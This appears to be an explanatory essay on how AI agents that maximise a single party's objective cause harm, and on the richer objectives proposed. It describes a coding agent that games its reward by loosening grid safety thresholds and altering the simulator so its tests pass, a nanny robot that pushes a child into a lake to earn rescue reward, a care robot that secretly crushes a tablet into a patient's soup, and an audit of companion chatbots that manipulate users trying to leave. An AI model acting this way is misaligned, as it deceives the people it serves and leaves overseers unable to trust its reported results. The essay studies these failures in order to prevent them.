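# How artificial agents that maximise one party's objective cause harm, and the richer objectives proposed

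## What it means to give a machine one objective

An artificial agent is a program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. The goal must be in a form the machine can compute with, so designers often supply a utility function, which gives each outcome a number that the agent tries to maximise. Economists used utility functions to model human choice long before engineers used them to build machines. The approach is simple and general, but it causes several related kinds of harm because the agent gives no weight to anything its function leaves out.

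In an invented example, a service robot carries parcels through an office building and can choose between two routes. On the fast route, it has to wait for a lift in a doorway, blocking the way for 40 seconds. This route takes 60 seconds nine times out of ten, and 120 seconds the tenth time, when the corridor beyond the lift is crowded. The slow route blocks nothing and always takes 80 seconds. The robot's utility function is minus the number of seconds the trip takes. The fast route scores 0.9 × (−60) + 0.1 × (−120) = −66 on average and the slow route scores −80, so the robot takes the fast route and blocks the doorway.

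The figure of −66 is an expected utility. Briggs (2014), in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, defines this as the average utility of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. An agent maximises expected utility by picking the act with the highest average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls this the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, meaning rationality in the choice of means, and sets out four challenges to it. One is that some goods may be incommensurable, so that no number fairly expresses how much of one makes up for the loss of another. This challenge bears directly on machines, because a designer who writes a utility function takes a position on it, knowingly or not.

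### Whose interests the number counts

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, which in the example is the firm that runs the robot. A bystander is anyone else the agent affects, such as a visitor stuck behind the doorway. A metric is a measurable quantity that stands in for what the principal cares about. Seconds per trip is a metric that reflects the firm's desire for prompt parcels, but not its desire for unscratched walls and visitors who come back. Designers use metrics because what the principal cares about is hard to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers can easily measure advertising revenue, can measure the quality of engagement only with some effort, and can hardly measure the well-being of the community at all.

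A self-interested objective counts only the agent's own reward or payoff, and is modelled on the selfish person of economic theory. Edgeworth wrote in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) that the first principle of economics is that "every agent is actuated only by self ...", and Sen started from that sentence when he criticised this view of people in *Rational Fools* (1977). In *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Parkes and Wellman describe AI research as an attempt to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the mythical, perfectly rational agent of neoclassical economics.

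A perfectly rational agent need not be selfish, though. In a paper on Sen's work, Martins describes Sen's distinction between two accounts of rational choice, one that requires only internal consistency and one that assumes the pursuit of self-interest. A utility function requires only consistency. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, notes that it can express any preferences that are complete (they rank every pair of outcomes) and transitive (they contain no circles). Unselfish preferences could meet both conditions, so if a maximising machine behaves selfishly, the fault lies in the objective its designers gave it.

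For a machine, "own reward" also means something narrower than it does for a person. In reinforcement learning, an agent is trained by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward, and its only aim is to collect as much reward as it can over time. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, compares such an agent to a utilitarian, who judges each act by the total good it produces, while insisting that utilitarianism is not a form of egoism. Both maximise a total, but the moral comparison holds only if the agent's reward measures everyone's good, which a nanny robot's reward of one point per rescue does not.

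A single-principal objective, such as the parcel robot's, counts only one principal's interest, or a metric for it. An agent with this kind of objective can be entirely loyal and still harm bystanders, because the objective omits their interests. It can also harm the principal when the metric differs from the principal's real interest.

An other-regarding objective gives weight to people besides the agent and its principal. Suppose the designers deduct *w* points for every second the robot blocks the doorway. The robot now loses 66 + 40*w* points on the fast route and still loses 80 on the slow one, so it takes the slow route once *w* exceeds 0.35. If *w* is 0.2, it still blocks the doorway, even though its objective is other-regarding. The size of the weight is therefore an ethical choice, and Roff describes the options philosophers have proposed. On an agent-neutral view, each person's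 interest counts the same whoever the agent is, which would put *w* at 1 if a visitor's second matters as much as the firm's. On an agent-relative view, the agent may favour those it stands in some relation to, as parents favour their children. A constraint, unlike a weight, is a limit that no gain in utility can override. If the designers forbid the robot to stand in doorways, it takes the slow route even when the fast one would save an hour.

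### Why leaving something out is not neutral

Leaving something out of a utility function gives it a weight of zero. This is not impartiality, because a maximiser will sacrifice anything with zero weight for any gain in its score, however small. Suppose the parcel robot could save one more second by unhitching its trailer and leaving it in a doorway for an hour. It would do so, because the score would improve from −66 to −65, and it would leave the trailer there for a week for the same gain. Even a very small weight on obstruction would prevent this. At *w* = 0.01, blocking the doorway for an hour lowers the score by 36 points, far more than the one point gained, though a weight that low would not prevent the original 40-second wait.

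A machine can cause this harm without malice. There may be no harm when the goods its objective counts do not compete with those it omits. For example, a robot that takes the quickest route causes its neighbours no trouble if that route happens to avoid doorways. According to Hibbard, most people given an instruction such as "maximise profits" balance it against unstated norms, such as the one against stealing, but a machine does so only if its instructions include those norms.

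Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turned the argument into a theorem. Their model has a person, a robot and a world containing several goods. The person benefits from more of any good, but increasing any of them uses up a shared, limited resource. The person gives the robot a proxy utility function that rises with some of the goods and leaves out the others. The robot then raises the proxy step by step, as far as possible.

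A preliminary result shows that if the process settles at some final state, every omitted good ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted good were still above its minimum, the robot could give up a little of it, spend the freed resource on a counted good and so raise the proxy, which means that the process would not have ended. The proof does not depend on what the person wants, so it also applies to a bystander's goods that draw on the same resource, even when the objective captures the principal's interest perfectly.

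An example with two goods shows what determines whether the person ends up worse off. Let *x* be speed of delivery and *y* be free passage through the building, with a budget of *x* + *y* = 4. An amount *z* of either good is worth 1 − 2⁻ᶻ to the firm, so each extra unit is worth half as much as the one before. Amounts can be negative. When *y* is below zero, the obstruction does real damage, which grows as *y* falls. At first a visitor misses a train, and later an ambulance crew cannot reach a patient. The robot's proxy is *x* alone.

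| Speed *x* (the proxy) | Passage *y* (omitted) | The firm's true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −2 | −2.02 |
| 10 | −6 | −62.00 |

At first, speed is scarce, and the robot helps by providing more of it. True utility is highest when both goods are at two. After that, the proxy keeps rising by equal steps while true utility falls faster and faster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in true utility when they simulated their recommender with four goods, whichever two they put into the proxy.

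### The conditions of the theorem

The main theorem rests on two conditions. First, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted good must be able to fall far enough. Given the first condition, for any level of utility, however low, there is a floor such that if an omitted good can fall below it, fully optimising the proxy brings the person's utility down to that level or lower. If the proxy rises unevenly, the person's utility may recover for a while, but it will keep falling back. Without compactness, the guarantee fails.

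The example satisfies the first condition because each good has diminishing returns. If every unit of speed and of passage were worth one point, every state in the table would be worth four points, and the robot could shift resources forever without making the firm worse off. The floor matters just as much. If building regulations stopped *y* from falling below 0, the robot would stop there, and the firm's utility would fall modestly, from 1.38 to 0.94. With that floor, a firm that started with *x* at −1 and *y* at 5, worth −0.03, would even have gained.

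Real systems can fail to meet these conditions. Omitted goods do not always compete with counted ones, and laws or physical barriers often limit how far they can fall. Few machines optimise anything to the limit, and developers commonly revise an objective when the results look bad. The model also assumes that the robot has exactly the objective the person gave it, but Hadfield (2025) warns in *An Economy of AI Agents* that, with agents trained by current methods, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". The theorem is best read as a description of what to look for: a shared resource, an omitted good that can fall a long way, and an optimiser that nobody stops.

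Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two changes to the model. In one, the robot holds every omitted good constant, so any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain for the person, but the robot has to know a long and partly unknown list of things to leave alone. In the other, the person watches the robot and revises the proxy. In the table, a firm that halts the robot when speed and passage are both at two keeps the best state available. This works only if the robot wastes nothing, moves slowly compared with the person's reactions and leaves the person able to intervene. If the robot might destroy any amount of passage for a tiny gain in speed, the safest policy is to switch it off at once, which yields nothing. Assistance games, models in which a machine serves people's preferences while uncertain what they are, build the revising into the agent.

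Later work mostly relaxes the assumption that whole goods are missing from the objective. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a proxy that is correct except that it gives a small reward for a means to the real goal. In its example, reaching the real goal earns a large reward *M* but then commits the agent to a very long time in an ordinary state. A proxy that gives *M*/20 for staying at the means is enough to keep the agent there permanently, much as someone who comes to enjoy saving may never buy the house they were saving for. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, reports results on proxies that contain random error. As extreme errors become more common relative to extreme successes, optimising such a proxy hard becomes first useless and then harmful.

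Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a designer would have to give a very capable agent to make a fixed objective safe. Their baseline is an agent that knows nothing, such as a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there harmlessly. With superhuman skill and an arbitrary goal, the same robot would rearrange the world to suit that goal. Under their conditions, the information needed to avoid results much worse than the baseline grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by roughly the number of alternatives needed in case that outcome is unattainable. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest, loosely, terabytes multiplied by millions or billions. The proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing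 about the value of others, which is surely too pessimistic, though a second theorem allows for groups of outcomes with equal value. They also prove that, under a mild condition, a suitable proxy objective containing very little information still does some good if the agent's capability is kept low enough. They leave open what follows for systems that stop learning before deployment, as many current ones do.

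These results are all about models, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same pattern in practice. When chatbots are trained on a learned score that stands in for users' satisfaction, performance on the true goal improves at first and then declines as the score keeps rising. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably cautions that such mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful, and that stronger optimisation does not always leave people with less of what they wanted. The outcome depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

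### A wrong objective and a right one badly pursued

A robot may block a doorway even when its objective is correct. Suppose its designers penalise it heavily for every second it blocks a doorway. It may still block one because its laser scanner cannot see glass doors, or because its planning software considers only the first route it finds. In both cases the utility function ranks the outcomes correctly, but the machine fails to reach the best one. Marklund and colleagues' notation has separate symbols for the reward the agent maximises and the environment it has learned about, and an error can enter through either.

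The remedies differ, and a remedy for one fault can make the other worse. A better scanner fixes the robot that could not see the glass, but it would help the robot whose function counts only seconds find doorways to block that it had previously missed. One can test whether the objective is at fault by asking if the harm would remain even if the machine had perfect senses and perfect planning. If it would, the objective is at fault. In this sense, Marklund and colleagues attribute catastrophe to competence rather than incompetence.

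A failure caused by an agent's objective can look like faulty equipment. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that runs the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages on this grid are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An engineer investigating the resulting blackout would find badly set sensors and a broken simulator, and might well repair both but leave the reward unchanged.

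## A nanny robot rewarded for rescues

*Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* (Yun, Oren and Croitoru, 2022) describes a thought experiment in which a robot endangers a child because it is rewarded for saving children. Parents buy a nanny robot to keep their children busy, happy and safe. The robot receives a large positive utility for saving a child's life, a large negative utility if a child drowns, and a small negative utility if a child gets wet. Leaving a dry child alone scores 0. If the robot is confident it can rescue the child, it scores more by pushing the child into a lake and then pulling the child out. Its senses and planning work perfectly, so the fault lies in the objective.

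In the formal version, a rescued child is worth 0.5 and a child in the water −0.2. The penalty is smaller than the reward because a child in the water does not necessarily drown. The robot can push the child, rescue the child or go home. Yun and colleagues assign a value of 0.5 if the robot has gone home after a rescue, and −0.3 if it has gone home and left the child in the water.

Suppose the robot adds up the utility of every situation it passes through. A push subtracts 0.2 and a rescue adds 0.5, so each cycle of push and rescue adds 0.3, and ten cycles add 3. Going home after a rescue adds another 0.5 but ends the sequence. The robot can still get that 0.5 after another cycle, so it always puts off going home while it has time for one more.

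This is a self-interested objective that uses the robot's own reward for rescues as a proxy for the child's safety. It is a poor proxy because the robot gets no reward when the child never falls in. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) uses a similar objective in a working simulation. Its search-and-rescue agent gains 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for each person it is carrying, and loses 100 for each death, with further deductions for time and exposure to hazards. A person who was never in danger adds nothing to this total. That does no harm as long as the agent can't put anyone in danger, but the nanny robot can endanger the child.

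If designers set the penalty for a child in the water at 0.5 or more, the robot would gain nothing from the cycle. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) argues that such tuning is not enough in general. Its example is a battery-powered robot that resuscitates people. Designers can make a life worth more than a full battery, but if resuscitating one person now would leave the robot unable to resuscitate several later, it may maximise expected utility by recharging while that person dies. At least some ethicists would say it ought to save the person, and the paper claims that one can construct such cases for any assignment of utilities. A utilitarian could accept the recharging, so the example will not persuade everyone.

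### Scoring a whole sequence

Yun and colleagues keep the numbers and change what the robot scores. Instead of valuing each situation separately, their robot values the whole sequence. Utility functions allow this because, as Hibbard points out, they can rank whole histories, and "a rescue after an accident is better than a rescue after a push" is a preference of that kind. The difficulty is to find a formula that produces the right numbers. Yun and colleagues try three:

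- The mean score is the average utility of all the situations in the sequence.
- The blame score ignores good situations and also the one in which the sequence starts. It adds up the negative utilities after the start and divides by the number of bad situations in the whole sequence, counting repeats and a bad start.
- The occurrence score is the same, except that it first divides each negative utility by the number of times that situation has occurred so far. The second time the child is in the water counts half as much as the first, and the third time a third as much.

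The table gives their results for sequences that start with the child already in the water, with the plain sum added for comparison.

| Sequence | Sum | Mean | Blame | Occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In water | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| In water, robot goes home | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| In water, rescued | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| In water, rescued, robot goes home | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
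| In water, rescued, pushed | 0.1 | 0.03 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| In water, rescued, pushed, rescued | 0.6 | 0.15 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| In water, rescued, pushed, rescued, pushed | 0.4 | 0.08 | −0.13 | −0.06 |

Yun and colleagues want one rescue to score higher than a rescue followed by a push and another rescue. The sum scores the longer sequence higher. The mean gives both sequences 0.15, so the extra push and rescue don't change the robot's score. The blame and occurrence scores rank the single rescue higher, as intended.

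Under the blame score, a sequence that ends with the child still in the water scores 0, the same as a rescue. A robot that finds a child in the lake therefore has no reason to push anyone, but it also has no reason to help. Going home would lower its score by 0.15, so it has a reason to stay, but it can stand on the bank and watch without losing anything.

Part of this problem comes from the model, which has no action for waiting. If designers add one, a child who stays in the water for another step counts as a second bad situation. Watching then scores −0.1, so the robot again has a reason to help. But the score still doesn't depend on who caused the fall. It drops by the same amount whether the child slips in while the robot is making lunch or the robot pushes the child in.

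The formulas also give odd results when the sequence starts with the child safe on the bank. The first push brings both scores to −0.2. Later pushes don't change the blame score, because it is an average and the average stays at −0.2. They raise the occurrence score, first to −0.15 and then to about −0.12. A robot that plans ahead would never push the child, since 0 is the best score it can get. But a robot that has knocked the child in once by accident can improve its occurrence score by doing it again.

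### Why no score has every desired property

Yun and colleagues also list properties that a good score should have. They report the following for eight of them:

| Property | Requirement | Mean | Blame | Occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-recovery | Adding situations never raises the score | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loss conservation | Whatever lowers the score must itself score 0 or less | No | Yes | Yes |
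| Redundancy | A repeat changes the score less than the first time did | No | No | Yes |
| Independence | Situations outside the sequence make no difference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decreasing benefits | Successive gains get smaller | No | Yes | Yes |
| Increasing losses | Successive losses get larger | No | No | No |
| Zero initialisation | A single situation scores 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Value initialisation | A single situation scores its own utility | Yes | No | No |

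A ninth property, weak additivity, requires that adding a good situation never lowers the score and adding a bad one never raises it. The mean can violate this, because adding a mildly good situation lowers a high average.

No formula could satisfy every property on the list, because zero initialisation and value initialisation contradict each other unless every situation has a value of zero. None of the three scores has increasing losses, because each divides by a count that grows with the sequence. In the first table, one push lowers the blame score by 0.1 and the next lowers it by only 0.03. The inequality printed for this property requires shrinking losses instead, but the three scores fail that version too. The "yes" for the occurrence score under non-recovery looks like a mistake, because a rise from −0.2 to −0.15 is a recovery.

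Non-recovery is also a questionable goal. It means that a later good deed should not cancel a bad one, which stops the robot from profiting from its own pushes. But it also means that no rescue can improve the robot's score, even after a genuine accident. The robot then helps only if standing by lowers its score further. Yun and colleagues describe their paper as preliminary ideas and a "call-to-arms", and it is best read that way.

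### A vacuum cleaner that makes its own dirt

Russell and Norvig (1995) give a similar, older example in their standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*. They warn that if designers measure a cleaning agent by the amount of dirt it cleans up, a clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly remove it. In a later version of the chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, a vacuum cleaner spends an eight-hour shift cleaning up dirt, dumping it on the floor and cleaning it up again.

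The chapter's remedy is to give the agent one point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with a penalty for electricity use and noise. In the textbook's world of two squares, a clean floor earns two points per step, and dumping dirt reduces this until the agent cleans it up.

The same idea works for the nanny robot. Suppose it earns 0.5 for every minute the child is out of the water, whether or not a rescue came first, and −0.2 for every minute the child is in it. Leaving the child alone earns 0.5 a minute. Repeatedly pushing the child in and rescuing them a minute later, with a minute out of the water each time, earns an average of 0.15 a minute. The robot now has a reason to rescue quickly and not to push, so this is a better repair than the blame score. It works because it no longer treats "rescued" as better than "never in danger". Rewarding situations instead of actions is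 not enough, since Yun and colleagues already assign their numbers to situations.

Rewarding the robot for each minute the child stays dry also has gaps, since it gives the robot a reason to keep the child indoors all summer. The chapter points out that an agent that always does a mediocre job can achieve the same average cleanliness as one that cleans energetically but takes long breaks. This hardly matters for floors, but a child can drown in a few minutes, and many hours of safety do not make up for that.

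Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, met the same problem while building a simulation. Her robot delivers a package across a narrow bridge. People also cross the bridge, and they may fall into the river or be knocked in by the robot. She expected that a reward for each rescue would probably teach the robot to push people in, so she rewarded it only when the river went from having people in it to having none. A robot in the middle of a rescue then gains nothing by knocking someone else in, because that only delays the reward. With this reward alone, though, the robot could still collect more reward by emptying the river, pushing someone in and emptying it again. Her design limits the opportunity to do this by having a separate reasoning unit call on the rescue behaviour when there is someone to rescue.

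### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Designers often reward an agent for progress as well as for reaching its goal, a technique called reward shaping. Without these extra rewards, the agent may wander for a long time before it learns anything. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle towards a target. Its designers rewarded it for getting closer but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. Dargasz predicted such a loop for an imaginary nanny robot, but this trained agent actually learned one.

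Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper behind those slides, trace such faults to a particular kind of extra reward and describe a kind that avoids them. The designer first gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which might measure how close the agent is to its goal. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives the extra reward

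F = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for every step of delay. When γ is 1, the extra reward is the change in potential. An agent that returns to where it started has gained as much potential as it has lost, so the extra rewards around any loop, including the bicycle's, add up to zero.

The nanny robot's potential could be 0 when the child is safe and −0.5 when the child is in the water. With γ at 1, pushing the child in earns −0.5 and rescuing the child earns 0.5, so the cycle earns nothing. The total is also zero with discounting. With γ at 0.9, for example, the push earns −0.45, and the rescue one step later earns 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

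Although the robot now loses by pushing a child in and gains by rescuing one, the shaping rewards leave it indifferent between saving a child it finds in the water and watching forever. An immediate rescue earns 0.5. If the robot does nothing, with γ at 0.9, it receives 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.5 = 0.05 at every step. Over an unlimited future, with discounting, these rewards also add up to 0.05 ÷ 0.1 = 0.5.

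This follows from Ng and colleagues' proof that potential-based rewards leave the agent's best policy unchanged. Shaping can help the robot learn to rescue the child sooner if the original objective gives it a reason to, but shaping can't supply that reason. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy, unless the designer can assume more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to all changes to a reward that preserve the best policies.

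Shaping can therefore correct badly chosen hints, but the objective still has to come from somewhere else, such as the count of dry minutes. If the rewards for a push and a rescue add up to zero, the robot also loses no reward by pushing someone who is in its way. One reward function that Dargasz discusses gives −1 for pushing a person into the water, 1 when everyone has been rescued and 1 for delivering the package. If someone blocks the bridge, the robot can push them in, pull them out and deliver the package, and apart from discounting, its total reward is the same as if it had hurt nobody.

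Designers can penalise the push itself by giving the action a negative utility. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) assigns utilities to both actions and facts about the world, because some ethical principles treat an act as bad whatever its effects. If a push has a utility of −1, each cycle in Yun and colleagues' example changes from a gain of 0.3 to a loss of 0.7. However, designers have to list the bad actions in advance. A robot penalised for pushing could still leave the garden gate open or roll a ball towards the lake.

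### Measuring blame

A causal definition of blame would cover the gate and the ball as well as the push. Yun and colleagues point to one in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which compares what the agent did with what it could have done. Each alternative's score is the probability of the bad outcome given the agent's action minus its probability given the alternative, or zero if the difference is negative. If the alternative would have cost the agent more than the action it chose, the score is multiplied by (*N* − extra cost) ÷ *N*, where *N* is a number larger than any action's cost. The degree of blame is the highest score.

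The following probabilities and costs are invented. The child is certain to fall in if the robot pushes, and has a 1 per cent chance of falling in if it stands still. Standing still costs no more than pushing, so a robot that pushes has a degree of blame for the fall of 0.99. If the child instead slips in without being pushed, the probability of drowning is 0.9 if the robot stands by and 0.1 if it attempts a rescue, a difference of 0.8. If the rescue costs 2 units in damage to the robot and *N* is 10, a robot that stands by has a degree of blame for the drowning of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If it attempts the rescue and the child still drowns, its degree of blame is zero.

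This corrects both faults in the earlier blame score, which did not distinguish a push from an accident and could be the same for standing by as for a rescue. If designers subtract *b* times the degree of blame from the robot's utility, a push followed by a rescue has utility 0.3 − 0.99*b*, which is negative once *b* exceeds about 0.3.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner include cost to reflect how people ordinarily judge each other. In one of their examples, Bob could save Tom only by giving up his own life, and we do not normally blame him for declining. A robot's designers would have to decide whether the robot's destruction counts as a cost of that kind.

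Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat praise differently. They compare an action with a default, usually doing nothing, because otherwise Bob would deserve praise for not shooting Tom. For the nanny robot, the result depends on what counts as one action. If "push and then rescue" is a single plan, it makes the child no safer than doing nothing would have, so it deserves no praise by that comparison. If the rescue is judged separately, the default is leaving the child in the water, and the rescue looks praiseworthy. A designer who rewarded the robot for the praiseworthiness of each separate action could therefore restore the original incentive to push the child in.

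Their definition of intention uses a similar comparison. Roughly, an agent intends to affect an outcome if it would have had no reason to act as it did had that outcome been certain anyway. If the child were going to fall into the lake anyway, the nanny robot could wait and collect its reward for the rescue without pushing. It therefore intends the fall as well as the rescue. A robot that knocks a child into the lake while running to put out a fire would still run if the child were going to fall in anyway, so it does not intend the fall. The degree of blame does not depend on this difference, so designers who think it important would have to add it separately.

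They would also have to choose whose probabilities to use. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who prescribes a drug he honestly believes is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings. They would judge him by the probabilities he should have had. A poor model of lakes should not excuse a robot either, but someone then has to specify what a good model would have predicted.

Blame is harder to assign in groups. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, many fishermen overfish and the stocks collapse, yet each may have a low degree of blame because he believed the others would overfish whatever he did. Two nanny robots could fail in a related way. If each is 95 per cent sure that the other will rescue a drowning child, each has a degree of blame of at most 0.05 for standing by, and both may let the child drown. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating the group as a single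 agent and then dividing the blame among its members, but say that how to do this needs further research.

A deduction for blame is still weighed against the reward, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. A constraint against pushing would avoid this, but it might also forbid a push that saves someone. Dargasz's robot learns rules from a "moral judge", which in her experiments was a program standing in for a person. One rule forbids pushing people off the bridge, another requires rescuing anyone in the water, and the robot learns from the judge's feedback which takes priority. In her simulated dilemma, the robot put the rescue first and risked pushing one person off the bridge to reach another who was drowning. Dargasz considers this arguably justified. She also found that the robot's version of the rule against pushing could differ from the judge's. Training had penalised only actual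 pushes, but the judge's version required the robot to stay off the bridge whenever somebody else was on it.

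## A care robot and a patient who refuses

A care robot for older people has to deal with refusals, unlike the nanny robot, because a child who falls into a lake wants help. In an invented example, a robot in the home of an 82-year-old woman reminds her every evening at eight to take a tablet for her blood pressure. One evening she refuses. She knows what the tablet is for and gives no reason. The robot's next action depends on whether its objective counts the interest of the clinic that prescribed the tablet, the company that made the robot, or the patient.

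If the clinic is the principal and its metric is doses taken, the robot scores one point when the patient swallows the tablet and nothing otherwise. Suppose each further reminder has a 20 per cent chance of changing her mind, so that four more give a 59 per cent chance of a dose. Reporting her to her daughter, who will telephone and plead, works 70 per cent of the time. Crushing the tablet into her soup works 95 per cent of the time, so the robot does that. Its objective gives no weight to her annoyance, her privacy or her wish to know what she is eating, so it will nag, report or deceive her, whichever works best.

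The hidden dose may not even serve the clinic. If the patient refused the tablet because it makes her dizzy, the hidden dose could cause a fall. She may also stop eating what the robot serves if she discovers the deception.

Making the patient's wellbeing the robot's objective, instead of doses, helps less than one might expect. Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, ask whether a robot that promotes a patient's good would deceive her about a terminal illness, or stop a surgeon who is about to cut her open. They add that people disagree about what wellbeing is and how far into the future to count it. Christopher Cloos's Utilibot, discussed in Misselhorn's *Machine Ethics in Care* (2024), measures wellbeing through pulse, blood pressure, heart rhythm, temperature and blood oxygen, and chooses the action that promises one user the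 greatest benefit. It might well detect an approaching heart attack, but a refusal would show up in these readings as a faster pulse at most. Misselhorn objects that the design monitors a person all day without regard for their privacy.

### When the maker counts minutes

Now suppose the robot maximises its maker's metric, the time people spend with the device. If a patient takes her tablet at once, the exchange ends in ten seconds, while a refusal can extend it to twenty minutes. The metric doesn't count whether she takes the tablet, so the robot does better by prolonging the discussion. It also has a reason to keep her at home when she wants to visit a neighbour.

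There is evidence of this kind of behaviour in chat apps, though not in robots. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how apps that offer friendship or romance with a chatbot respond when a user says goodbye. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent contained a farewell, and the share rose above half in some of the longest.

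A language model, GPT-4o, played the user in the audit. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a scripted farewell. The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six apps, and two of them independently judged whether each reply was manipulative. Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the 1,000 replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes mental wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies, so the rate for all six is 31 per cent. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included pleading, demanding an answer and describing the chatbot as physically holding the user back.

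An experiment tested whether such replies work. After 15 minutes with a chatbot, 1,161 people said goodbye and received one of six replies, chosen at random. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table gives the averages.

| Reply to the farewell | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
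|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 97.8 | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63.3 | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Demands an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43.1 | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 41.7 | 0.93 | 70.0 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. The hint worked best, apparently by making people curious. De Freitas and colleagues found the same effect in another 1,160 people, whether they had chatted for five minutes or fifteen. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, people said again that they wanted to leave in 75.4 per cent and responded politely in 42.8 per cent. Some people evidently stayed so that they could leave politely, but a maker that measured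 success in minutes would count their extra time as success.

Participants were randomly assigned to different replies, so the experiment supports the claim that the replies caused people to stay. It probably overstates how well the replies would keep people who really wanted to leave, because the researchers told participants when to say goodbye. The audit cannot show why commercial apps send such replies, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether they come from optimising the model, from developers' instructions or from side effects of training. The audit found no such replies from Flourish, which fits the idea that a firm's aims shape its chatbot, but this is weak evidence because Flourish is only one app and differs from the others in many ways.

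Market pressure may not correct the problem. As the last column shows, pleading and restraint put people off, but the most effective tactic did not significantly change their intention to quit. According to a 2026 summary by the HBS AI Institute, curiosity is less likely to make people stay when they perceive an intention to manipulate them. This gives the maker a reason to prefer tactics users do not notice.

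### When the robot does whatever the patient asks

Making the patient the principal removes both incentives. Suppose the robot gains a point for every request it carries out and loses one whenever it goes against her wishes. When she refuses the tablet, the robot puts it away. But if she asks for a fourth glass of wine after taking a sleeping pill, the robot brings it, even though the combination could harm her.

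Adults may drink as they please, and a human carer might also bring her the glass of wine, but only her latest request can affect what the robot does. It ignores the risk that she will fall on her way to bed, her remark that morning that she wanted to drink less, and the risk that she will hurt someone else in the room. It even has a reason to offer her more wine, because each offer she accepts becomes another request it can carry out.

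The robot could instead serve the patient's preferences about her life as a whole, rather than her momentary requests. Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, attributes this approach to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose machines would be unsure of those preferences, as in an assistance game. Such a robot might hesitate over the wine, since the patient presumably prefers a life without a broken hip, but the same reasoning brings back the problem with the tablet.

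Wright imagines declining a treatment because she fears the pain, although she knows the treatment would be good for her overall. A machine that maximises the satisfaction of her preferences may conclude that she "really" wants the treatment, and force or manipulate her into having it. Her refusal then has no authority over the machine, which treats it as an obstacle to what it has calculated she wants.

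One reply is that people also have preferences about how others treat them. If the patient values the treatment at 10 points and being manipulated at minus 15, the machine should leave her alone. Wright anticipates this reply and answers that the machine would still, at best, treat the patient like a child who won't take her medicine. She favours a machine modelled on Kant's view of people as able to choose their own ends for moral reasons. It would respect the patient's decision first and help with her fear second, whereas the preference-satisfying machine would help with her fear in order to get the treatment done.

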